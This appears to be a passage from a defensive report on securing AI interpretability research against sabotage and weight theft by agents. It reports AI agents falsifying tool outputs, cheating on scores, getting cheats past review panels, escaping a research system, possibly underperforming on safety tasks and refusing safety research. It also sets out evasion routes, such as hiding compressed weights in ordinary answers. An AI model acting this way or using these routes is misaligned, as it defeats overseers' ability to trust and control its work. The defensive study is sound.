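Research on released models is also mixed. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models from 2025 as research assistants and found no sabotage, although two often refused to help with safety research. When a model refuses, the researcher at least knows that the work isn't done. The models could often tell the sabotage tests from real use when asked, and a model that intended sabotage might wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

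OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks presented as safety research than similar tasks without that framing. According to Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, much of the difference remained after OpenAI excluded refusals and runs in which the model stated an intention to withhold help. This doesn't prove deliberate sabotage, since the safety framing might have affected the model's performance in some other way. Either way, a weak result could lead people to abandon a good method.

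### Can auditors recognise sabotage?

Shenoy and colleagues tested how well people can detect sabotage when they have most of the evidence. A human researcher carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then made 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a false conclusion. The 25 auditors could read the report, code and activity logs, use AI assistants and run their own experiments. They had 90 minutes for each audit and knew that half the projects they might receive were sabotaged.

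The auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. Given a random audit of a sabotaged project and a random audit of an honest one, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Auditors fully identified the sabotage in 17% of opportunities and missed it completely in 74%. The best AI auditors probably did better, even though they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73% on the same comparison and fully identified the sabotage in 32% of opportunities.

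Sabotage was hard to recognise because it often looked like an ordinary research decision. In one project, the researcher trained a model on 10,000 examples instead of 20,000, which weakened the effect under study. An honest researcher might do that to save money. Surprising results weren't a reliable warning either, because researchers who tried to predict the honest results got only about 40% fully right.

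False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. At one level of suspicion, auditors flagged 51% of audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of audits of honest ones. If only 1% of a laboratory's projects were sabotaged, the proportion of flagged projects that were really sabotaged would be:

(0.01 × 0.51) ÷ (0.01 × 0.51 + 0.99 × 0.31) ≈ 1.6%

About 60 honest projects would be flagged for each sabotaged one. A laboratory can use a flag to decide what to check again, but not to conclude that an agent is malicious.

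The study may overstate how hard it is to detect sabotage in some ways. The saboteur was a skilled person who already knew the honest results, and the logs did not include the saboteur's conversations with coding agents. An AI agent's written reasoning could give auditors more evidence. On the other hand, a saboteur may choose only attacks that are hard to detect. When the researcher selected the two attacks they thought auditors were least likely to understand, neither the human nor the AI auditors identified any part of them.

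### Protecting the weights

Preventing tampering is more dependable than judging an agent's intentions afterwards. A laboratory can hash a model's weights before and after each run and compare the two values. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing Gemma-2-9B's 18 gigabytes of weights would take nine seconds. If the experiment is supposed to train the model, the laboratory should expect a new hash and record which run produced it.

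The hash has to cover the copy of the weights that the experiment used, because hashing the file on disk won't reveal changes to the copy in memory. No hash of the weights will reveal a stored intervention on activations, such as NNsight allows, because the intervention changes the model's behaviour without changing the weights. A change made and reversed between the two checks would also go unnoticed. If the agent can run code in the process that computes the hash, the laboratory can't fully trust the result.

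It is safer to repeat any important measurement in a new process that the agent can't alter. That process takes a clean checkpoint from read-only storage, checks the checkpoint's signature if it has one, and then loads it. This removes changes to the weights and leftover interventions. Loading a large model takes several minutes, so instead of reloading after every step, researchers could reload only before measurements that go into the results store.

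Between restorations, a program could give the model a fixed set of prompts and compare its outputs with those of the clean version. This is less reliable than a hash, since outputs can differ slightly between graphics processors and a subtle change might not affect the outputs for any of the prompts. But it can catch interventions that a hash would miss.

### Logs and scorers outside the agent's control

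A program outside the sandbox should write the logs, and the agent's account should have no permission to change or delete them. The program can also link the entries so that later changes are visible:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the newest entry, H is a hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry would change every hash after it. The laboratory can detect the alteration as long as another machine has a copy of the latest hash.

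This protects entries after the program has recorded them, but an entry can already be false when it is recorded. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in the July 2026 incident, and METR found falsified tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts it studied. Investigators saw only small-scale falsification and no successful edit to the authoritative record. METR may have missed some cases because it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

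Comparing the agent's transcript with a record from a different part of the system can reveal discrepancies. If the transcript shows 30 measurements, for example, the model process should have logged 30 requests. The logs also need to include failed and abandoned runs so that reviewers can tell whether the agent reported its only result or its best of 20.

The scorer should run on another machine, with its test data out of the agent's reach. If that isn't possible, a laboratory can at least replace the scoring files with clean copies before calculating the final score. *Maco-RL* (2026), a project that trained agents partly on software tasks, isolated and restored its test files. The project also had to remove old copies of the solutions, because models had found them and used them to earn rewards.

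A remote scorer protects the score from tampering, but the agent may still influence what is measured. If the agent supplies both the answer and the data for testing it, as in the self-certification task, the score may be calculated correctly but be meaningless. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the metric outside the agent's control and recalculating results on data chosen to expose likely forms of cheating.

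Feedback from reviewers can also help an agent cheat. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents had up to five attempts to get a cheat past an AI review panel. They succeeded in 40.5% of cases when they received the panel's decision, its reasons and their earlier attempts, and in 20.3% when they received only a rejection. Honest agents need explanations to correct their mistakes, so a laboratory could explain ordinary errors but withhold details of how it detected apparent cheating.

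### Planted known answers

A laboratory can mix questions with known answers into an agent's normal work. For example, it might train a model to have a particular hidden behaviour and ask the agent to find it. It should also include models with no such behaviour, because otherwise an agent that always reports a discovery would pass every test. These tests can catch honest errors and invented results as well as cheating, since the laboratory knows what the agent should have found.

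The answers to the planted questions must be new, because Haklay and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent may remember a published finding without saying so. Public benchmarks therefore become less useful for this purpose as they get older. An agent might also recognise the planted questions and take more care with them, so they should look like the rest of its work, and the laboratory shouldn't reveal which ones they were.

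A perfect score on a few planted questions is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an agent gives a wrong answer 14% of the time. Its chance of getting 20 planted questions right is:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%

Twenty correct answers therefore can't confidently rule out an error rate of 14%, even if the planted questions are just like the real ones. Planted questions are more useful for finding unreliable agents than for proving that an agent is trustworthy.

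### What independent reruns can find

Reruns test the laboratory's actual results. Suppose 5% of them are false, the laboratory chooses 60 at random and each rerun of a false result exposes it. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Rerunning 60 results is a good way to learn whether a laboratory has a problem with false results, but it doesn't remove most of them. If 50 of 1,000 results were false, the reruns would find about three and leave about 47 in the results store.

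The calculation also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false result. If it does so only half the time, the chance of finding at least one false result falls from 95% to 78%, and the laboratory needs 119 reruns to get back to 95%. Of the 505 cheats that Huang and colleagues confirmed, 38 (7.5%) passed a rerun on new data. That failure rate alone would lower the chance only from 95% to about 94%.

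But those were mostly cheats that inflated a score, and testing on new data often exposes such cheats. If the agent instead designed the experiment badly, for example by choosing unsuitable prompts or measuring the wrong feature, rerunning its program on a clean checkpoint will usually produce the same wrong answer. Someone has to redesign the test from the original question, preferably without reading the agent's code first.

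A second AI reviewer doesn't provide an independent check if it sees the same evidence as the first, even if it is a different model. Huang and colleagues took 56 cheats that had fooled one panel of AI reviewers and showed them to a second panel of different models, which accepted 44. Both panels saw the same submitted code and scores, so the second could easily make the same mistakes.

Rerunning a random sample of results works poorly when false results are rare or someone has falsified a particular important result. If 1% of results are false, 60 reruns have a 45% chance of finding at least one. If a saboteur has falsified one crucial result out of 1,000, 60 reruns have a 6% chance of including it. The laboratory should therefore always rerun the results behind major decisions and choose others at random. It should make the random selection after the agent has submitted its work, so that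 the agent can't take more care over the results that will be checked.

Some true results will also fail to reproduce by chance. If 5% do, 60 reruns would produce about three false alarms, roughly as many as the false results they find. A second rerun can help tell the false alarms from the false results, but it would not show whether a result that repeatedly fails to reproduce came from a mistake or from sabotage.

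## Theft of weights and limits on what leaves

A laboratory can restore an altered model and rerun a falsified experiment, but it can't take back a stolen copy of the weights. Most defences against theft are meant to stop the copy from leaving, or to slow the transfer enough that someone has time to notice.

### What a thief would gain

A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warns that someone with the weights could run the model without these safeguards. They could also run it for as long as they liked, which matters because Anthropic thinks a model's help with biological or chemical weapons would mostly involve repeated conversations over a long period.

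A thief would also avoid the cost of training. Someone without the weights can imitate a model by training another model on its answers, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the imitations usually perform much worse than the original.

Anthropic expects stealing model weights to become more tempting as it closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page company document. The company also relies on a growing number of computing sites, and some providers have less mature security than others.

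Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, predicted in a keynote that models able to find security bugs would give defenders a permanent advantage within two to five years. He warned that a leak of the weights would reverse the advantage "overnight". The forecast comes from someone whose job is to protect weights, but it shows that the company sees theft as a danger to other people's computers as well as to its own business.

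### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most widely used scale for weight security in 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, divides attackers into five groups by capability and describes the level of security that would probably stop each one. A laboratory at level 3, for example, could probably stop the three least capable groups.

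| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
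| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A laboratory that has decided whom to defend against can use the scale to work out what security it would need, but the scale doesn't set the level a laboratory should reach.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. They consider these harder to protect than weights, because a laboratory can keep weights on a few central servers, while techniques exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A company might therefore aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its techniques only at level 2. For techniques, the first two levels mostly involve ordinary good practice, while the top two might require isolated buildings, government-style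 vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel.

An interpretability laboratory's private checkpoint may take up terabytes, but a researcher could describe in one paragraph which part of the model controls its refusals. Limits on how much data leaves the building can protect the checkpoint, but they can't protect a description that short.

### Where leading laboratories stand

In February 2026, Anthropic said that its security programme aims to protect weights from most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not from states that can develop new chains of attacks on unknown flaws. According to rud.is, the August report adds that no leading AI developer can currently stop such states. If so, none of them has reached RAND's level 4.

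The February document lists ten controls. For instance, a second employee has to approve access to weights, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Cloud rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control. Another rule rejects requests from unapproved networks even with valid credentials, so a stolen token should be useless on the thief's own computer.

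These controls are sensible, but outsiders have to take the company's word for how well they work. rud.is reports that the August document lists the same number of controls and redacts caveats about six of them without identifying which six. The secrecy is understandable, because publishing the caveats could help an attacker.

Anthropic's programme also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have continuing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Many interpretability researchers who study private models fit this definition. An agent that can run notebook code on the system holding the weights has much the same access. The protections the company is most confident about may therefore not cover these researchers and agents.

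The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent protections, including access logs, code review by several people and measures against insiders. But a contract can't prevent a determined employee at a hosting company from tampering with a machine that holds the weights, so the objection still applies to skilled attackers with physical access.

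### Why a limit on uploads slows theft

Without restrictions, even a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, could leave over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under two minutes. A limit on outgoing data changes this. If M is the model's size and E is the amount of data allowed out each day, the theft takes at least:

T = M ÷ E

Copying out the same 140-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a day would take 140 days. A two-terabyte model would take 20 days at 100 gigabytes a day.

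Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea of limiting uploads to prevent the theft of weights in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most secrets, such as source code or a dissident's emails, are small enough to be stolen before anyone can react. Weights are unusual because they are very large, while the text a model produces for its users is small.

An upload limit is also much simpler than most security measures. A device on the outgoing cable counts bytes and blocks further traffic at the limit, without needing to recognise their contents. It works even if an attacker has taken over every computer inside, provided the device is secure and data has no other way out. Redwood Research suggests splitting the signal from the cable so that several independent devices can count the bytes, perhaps with hardware from different manufacturers in case one has a hidden flaw.

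Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that restricting and compressing uploads would cheaply force anyone stealing the weights to get past a data centre's physical security. He estimated a 60% chance that it would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee.

A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimate very roughly that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about a terabyte. With a limit of a terabyte a day, a thief who could use all the permitted traffic would need only one day to take the model.

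Compressing the answers allows a tighter limit. In one method, machines on both sides of the boundary run the same small language model, which predicts the next word of each answer. The inner machine then sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced text to 18% of its original size, and adapting the small model to each subject reduced it to 9%. Tightening the limit to match would extend the one-day delay to five or ten days.

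Rinberg and colleagues also tried a method in which a weaker model outside the boundary asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to correct its own work. Each answer takes one bit. If the method always worked, the delay could reach 250 days. But the method recovered only 23–72% of the difference between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones, so companies can't yet use it for all their customers.

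### Anthropic's adoption of upload limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on how much data could leave its systems and called them more experimental than its other controls. It said the limits had already forced it to learn how data was leaving, which made unusual transfers easier to detect. It hoped to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, and said it might eventually have to keep weights on a network with no outside connection.

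Anthropic's February 2026 document includes the limits among its main controls but doesn't give the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate T. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and that the company has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights.

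In the conference talk *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*, Anthropic engineer Edher (2026) explains that the company hasn't disconnected its clusters because researchers work remotely and need some connection. The weights take up several terabytes, whereas legitimate research traffic amounts to megabytes per second, so a limit on outbound data can hinder theft of the weights while still allowing research traffic.

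Even at 10 megabytes a second, an attacker could send out 864 gigabytes a day and steal a two-terabyte model in a little over two days. A rate limit therefore works much better alongside a limit on the total amount each project may send out over days or weeks.

### Activations take up far more space than text

A research cluster has no customers, so it could in principle have a much lower limit on outgoing data than a public service. But interpretability researchers want the model's internal values, which take up much more data than the text it writes.

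Consider a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers for every token. Meta's Llama 3 70B has these dimensions. Saving the output of every layer for one token, at two bytes per number, takes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

This is about 1.3 megabytes, or more than 300,000 times the size of the token as text. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the number of tokens whose activations would take up the same space is:

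140,000,000,000 ÷ 1,310,720 ≈ 107,000

A single novel contains about that many tokens, so a researcher who downloaded every layer's activations for one novel would use about as much of the upload allowance as a thief who took the whole model.

| What leaves the boundary | Size | Amount equal in size to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One token of text | About 4 bytes | 35 billion tokens |
| One token's activations from one layer | 16,384 bytes | 8.5 million tokens |
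| One token's activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 megabytes | 107,000 tokens |
| A summary of 100 rounded numbers | About 125 bytes | 1.1 billion summaries |

Large experiments can produce too much data to download even if they save only one layer. Researchers often train sparse autoencoders on activations from a billion tokens or more, and for one layer of this model, a billion tokens of activations would be about 16 terabytes, more than 100 times the size of the weights. At the megabytes per second that Edher describes, the connection could carry activations from every layer for only a few tokens each second.

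If a laboratory raised the limit to allow such downloads, the limit would no longer protect the model. An attacker could also label a file of weights as activations, and checks on outgoing files couldn't easily detect this because both contain long lists of numbers with no obvious pattern.

### Analysing data inside the boundary

The laboratory can avoid this conflict by analyzing the activations where they are. Redwood Research proposes placing researchers' servers next to the machines that run the model, with one limit on the data passing from the model to the servers and another on the data leaving for the outside world. Researchers could then study large amounts of data without sending it out. In an interpretability system, agents would record activations, train autoencoders and test features inside the outer boundary, and only their findings would leave.

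Those findings can be very small. If an agent tests whether a feature causes flattery, it only needs to report the layer, the feature number, the number of prompts and the rates of flattery with the feature on and off. A table of 100 numbers, each rounded to about three digits, contains around 1,000 bits, so hiding a 140-gigabyte model would take more than a billion such tables.

A program that the agent can't change should prepare these summaries for release. It can accept only the expected fields, round the numbers, count the bytes and keep a copy of everything it sends. These steps limit accidental leaks as well as theft. But they don't show whether a number reveals something confidential about the model or its training data, so a person should still review unusual releases.

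A chart saved as an image may be a thousand times larger than the numbers in it, so the laboratory could release the numbers instead and let researchers draw the chart outside. Free text is harder to restrict, because an agent can vary its wording without changing the meaning, and each choice could carry a little hidden information.

Remote desktops can undermine limits on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues assume that high-definition video takes about five megabits per second. At that rate, a researcher's screen could receive 18 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, and an attacker who controlled the picture could send out the 140-gigabyte model in about eight working days. A text terminal carries far less data but would be less pleasant for studying charts.

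Working inside the boundary is slower in other ways. Researchers can't open a saved activation on their own laptops when a result looks strange, and someone has to maintain analysis tools that would otherwise come from the internet. These inconveniences are hard to justify for a public model, but a laboratory that wants a strict upload limit for a private model has little choice but to accept them.

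Upload limits offer little protection for small private files. Rinberg and colleagues consider a 100-megabyte add-on that adapts a public model for private use. At one gigabyte of traffic a day, a thief could upload it in 2.4 hours. Similarly, if a laboratory saves its edits to a public model as a small set of changes, a thief needs to steal only those changes.

### Compressed weights leave sooner

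The formula for theft time assumes that the thief sends the weights at full size. Brown and colleagues investigated how far a thief could compress them first. Companies already compress weights to make models cheaper to run, but the compressed version has to work well immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further by accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with more training.

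Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal the weights of a GPT-4-sized model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed that the attacker had already broken in and was hiding pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers to 200,000 accounts. If each account received ten pages of text a day, the theft would take about 6,000 days at full size, or 188 days if the attacker could compress the weights 32-fold. If each account also received an image a day, it would take 118 days at full size and fewer than four with compression.

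They also assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. A thief using only text would then have about a 0.2% chance of finishing undetected without compression and an 83% chance with it. Both the detection rate and the amount of usable traffic are guesses, so the calculation is more useful for showing that speed helps a thief avoid detection than for predicting how long a real theft would take.

The evidence for the compression is uneven. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Brown and colleagues reduced each 16-bit weight to an average of 1.15 bits. After further training, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, compared with 56.5% originally. A seven-billion-parameter model lost much more accuracy, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much further training.

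Their claim that compression might reach 100-fold or more relies on larger models. The compressed weights of Llama 3 70B stayed numerically close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per weight, but the researchers didn't test whether the model could still answer questions. A cautious laboratory should plan for roughly tenfold compression now and treat 100-fold as possible.

Compression helps both sides. If a thief shrinks the weights by a factor of a, and the defender shrinks legitimate traffic by a factor of b and lowers the limit to match, the theft takes:

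T = (M ÷ E) × (b ÷ a)

The adapted small model in Rinberg and colleagues' tests compressed text about 11-fold, while Brown and colleagues' best-tested result for weights was about 14-fold compression. At these rates, the two effects nearly cancel, but the thief gains slightly. A research cluster can do better because it can replace most of its outgoing data with summaries, which no customer-facing service could do.

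### Checking answers and marking weights

Brown and colleagues' scenario depends on hiding stolen data in answers that look normal. A defender can make this harder by rerunning a sample of the requests on a trusted machine, with the same weights and random seed, and comparing the results. Even unaltered answers don't always match exactly, because processors differ slightly in their arithmetic, and this leaves an attacker a little room to hide data.

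Rinberg and another group of colleagues tested this check, called inference verification, in 2025. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, it reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. That would make theft by this route more than 200 times slower. The check depends on the trusted machine staying secure, and it requires extra computation.

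A research laboratory could use a similar check before releasing summaries. The trusted process that repeats an agent's important measurements could also block any summary that disagrees with its results. This works best for fixed measurements, because free-form commentary has no single correct answer to compare with.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights. In the first, they trained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3–10%. A theft that would have taken 100 days might take 103 to 110.

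In the second, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed, the defender regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way to undo this for one layer of a small model. Rebuilding an entire model seemed much harder, so the method may still slow a thief down, but a laboratory shouldn't depend on it.

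The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. After training the marked model on 1.2 million more tokens, the researchers still recovered all 128 bits of the mark correctly. They tested only one layer and didn't test attempts to remove the mark, so the evidence is stronger for ordinary use of a stolen model than for deliberate concealment.

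A watermark helps investigators discover which machine leaked a copy of the weights, but it doesn't prevent theft. Investigators also need to obtain the stolen copy, which they may never do if the thief keeps it on a private server. Marking takes so little effort that a laboratory could still reasonably give each research machine its own marked copy. The laboratory would have to record a different hash for each copy, and researchers would need to confirm that the mark didn't affect their measurements.

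### Clean rooms for outside auditors

Outside auditors may need access to a model's internals, but a company may not want to send them the weights. Confidential computing could solve this. It uses special processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. These processors can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software they started.

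McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe how a company and an auditor can use this to set up a clean room. The company supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the tests. They agree on the software that will run, and each checks the attestation before handing over its data. The auditor receives the results but never sees the weights, and the company doesn't see the auditor's private test data.

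Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried this with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors. It read the model's activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The proposed design would also let auditors steer the model, calculate gradients and see which of its specialised parts handled each input, while separate controls would restrict what could leave.

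Confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1 by about 33% with the interpretability tool attached, compared with 7% in ordinary use. A graphics processor normally records a long sequence of operations and replays it with one instruction. The tool's code can't run during a replay, so the main processor has to send the operations one at a time, and encryption adds a small delay to each exchange. These delays caused most of the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma think developers could reduce it by running only the layers under study this way.

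A slowdown of a third is acceptable for an audit that might otherwise not happen. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the service that Pour Demain used. But they publish the timings for each configuration, and the explanation for the delay fits those timings well.

An attestation can show that a particular program started on genuine hardware with particular settings, but not that the program is free of flaws or that its tests are good enough to find a dangerous behaviour. Both sides still have to read the code, or trust someone who has.

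A clean-room audit does not automatically show that the auditor tested the model the public uses. The clean room can record a hash of the weights, but someone still has to confirm that the company's servers run the model with that hash. A company could run its public service in the same kind of secure hardware and publish a matching attestation. Otherwise, the auditor has to trust the company or compare the two models' answers, which might not reveal a small difference.

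Everyone also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, whose keys make the attestation credible, and anyone with physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers published in October 2025, extracted such keys from Intel and AMD servers by tampering with their memory hardware. A clean room on a company-controlled site may therefore protect the auditor's secrets less well than it protects the company's. A neutral site would share the risk more evenly, but the company would have to send its weights there.

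Results can also leak information. An auditor who is allowed to download every activation can take out far more data than the weights contain, and encryption doesn't prevent this. A clean room, like any other research system, therefore needs to release only small, checked summaries. An auditor who finds something unexpected may then be unable to convince other people, because the company may refuse to release the necessary evidence. The auditor and the company should agree before the audit how to handle such a case, perhaps by letting a second auditor examine the full evidence inside the clean room.

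### Growing traffic, patient thieves and insiders

Critics of upload limits point out that traffic from AI services is growing quickly. One reader who replied to Rinberg and colleagues' post estimated that a data centre might now send out one to ten terabytes of text a day, about the size of a leading model. If traffic grows faster than models do, a limit that once delayed theft by weeks will delay it by only hours.

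Redwood Research expects a limit to how much traffic from a company's best model will grow. If people used a model far more than its developers had planned, the company would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Greenblatt calculated that a future model could write a short book for every person on Earth, and the compressed text would be only a tenth of the model's size if compression reached 0.1 bits per token. But his colleague's experiments reached only about one bit per token, which would make the text as large as the model. Growth in traffic is therefore a serious problem for public services, but it matters much less for a research cluster, where the laboratory decides what leaves.

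A patient thief can stay below any daily limit. Rinberg and colleagues answer that a theft lasting two years might not matter, because newer models would have replaced the stolen one. Investigators have time to find a theft that lasts weeks, and the limit's main purpose is to rule out thefts that finish before anyone can respond.

The extra time helps only if someone is watching. rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August report in which an employee's agent started other agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. None of them were monitored, and the company found out only because one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record that could confirm it. An agent that sent out a little data each day might have gone unnoticed.

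Insiders can sometimes avoid the limit by carrying a storage device out of the building, approving a large transfer or changing the limit itself. Redwood Research suggests a data centre with one entrance, searches for everyone who leaves and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch each other. Few laboratories will go that far, but any laboratory can require two people to approve a change to the limit, neither of whom is running the experiment that needs the change.

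Some attackers can get what they want by using a model, without taking its weights. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, although nobody accessed its weights. An upload limit can't prevent this kind of misuse, because the attacker may want only a few pages of text. The laboratory has to control who can send requests to the model by checking every account and program that uses it.

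## What published security guidance asks for

A laboratory that lets agents study a private model can choose from many defences, but very little law specifies which to adopt. Most published guidance comes from AI companies describing their own plans, or from specialists who want those companies to do more. OpenAI's guidance is the most specific because it describes repairs to a research system that agents had just escaped.

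### Who has to follow the guidance

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, security at RAND's level 4 is now only a recommendation, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause development if it can't put the required protections in place. Anthropic hasn't lowered any existing protection. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument applies better to pausing than to security, because a company can protect its own weights whether or not others do, although strict security also slows research.

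Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals with dates, which the company says are not hard commitments. In May 2026, for example, the company postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects by four and a half months to work on broader improvements.

Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026) in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes a stronger standard called Security Level 2+ but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company also reviews the safety of large internal rollouts once a model reaches certain capability levels. A single interpretability experiment might be too small to count as a large rollout.

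The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires makers of the most capable models to protect the model and the hardware it runs on, but it mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the reporting rules may not cover the internal-only model that carried out most of the July attack.

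Writing a framework that follows the Code may not be enough. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's framework might look like, drawing mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. METR warns that it doesn't believe the example is state of the art or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

US federal guidance is more general. NIST, the government's standards agency, publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and private laboratories can choose to use. In 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, but it is for organisations that run systems built by someone else. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* was still urging NIST to write voluntary security standards for leading AI developers, covering development as well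 as deployment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks from a company's internal use of its models. The law can make some promises enforceable, but Anthropic handles compliance with such laws in separate documents, so its voluntary policy doesn't automatically become binding.

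Two other documents are not binding. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists security controls for each stage of an AI system's life. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a laboratory could resist attacks by the most capable states, which is the top security level on RAND's scale. It is a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists. The group wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level within six months of deciding to.

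Several of these organisations now plan for an agent that causes harm itself. Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap assumes, for planning purposes, that a capable agent might try to evade oversight or steal a model, according to Axios (*Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, 2026). In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers whether the model could tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. That threat applies directly to agents that run interpretability experiments.

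| Guidance | Does it bind anyone? | Does it cover internal research? | Does it treat the agent as a possible source of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan after July | Only as company policy | Yes, this is its main subject | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy and roadmap | No, both are voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| Google's framework | No | Yes, including large internal rollouts | Yes, in the separate AI Control Roadmap |
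| EU Code of Practice | Not by itself, but the AI Act does | Yes, for models the Act covers | Yes, it includes theft and sabotage by models |
| NIST's control catalogue | US federal agencies | Yes, as for any computer system | Not specifically |
| RAND's deployment controls | No | They are for models in real-world use | They focus on theft and tampering |
| Thiergart and colleagues' draft | No | Yes, including interpretability | It names the threat but has no specific measures yet |

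### Reading activations and editing weights

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive models in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of a network that itself has no outside connection. Any work that needs direct access to the weights, including interpretability, would happen inside an enclave. All code would have to pass testing and be digitally signed before running there, and nobody could write code interactively inside the enclave. When AI models run research experiments, the code they write would run in confined environments outside the enclaves.

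These rules would prohibit the live notebooks that Goodfire recommends, at least beside a protected model. An agent could still study the model through functions that people had tested and signed, in effect a scoped interface, but it would have to wait for people to review each new function. If an agent needed 30 revisions to develop a method and each review took half a day, the reviews alone would take 15 working days. Developing methods on a public model first would avoid much of this delay.

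The draft is also meant to stop attackers from combining permitted operations to leak data. One possible solution is a fused kernel, which merges several steps of a model's computation into one program that reviewers can verify. This suits interpretability poorly because researchers often want the values between those steps. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such checks are feasible for interpretability, so a laboratory can't yet treat their draft as a finished design for this research.

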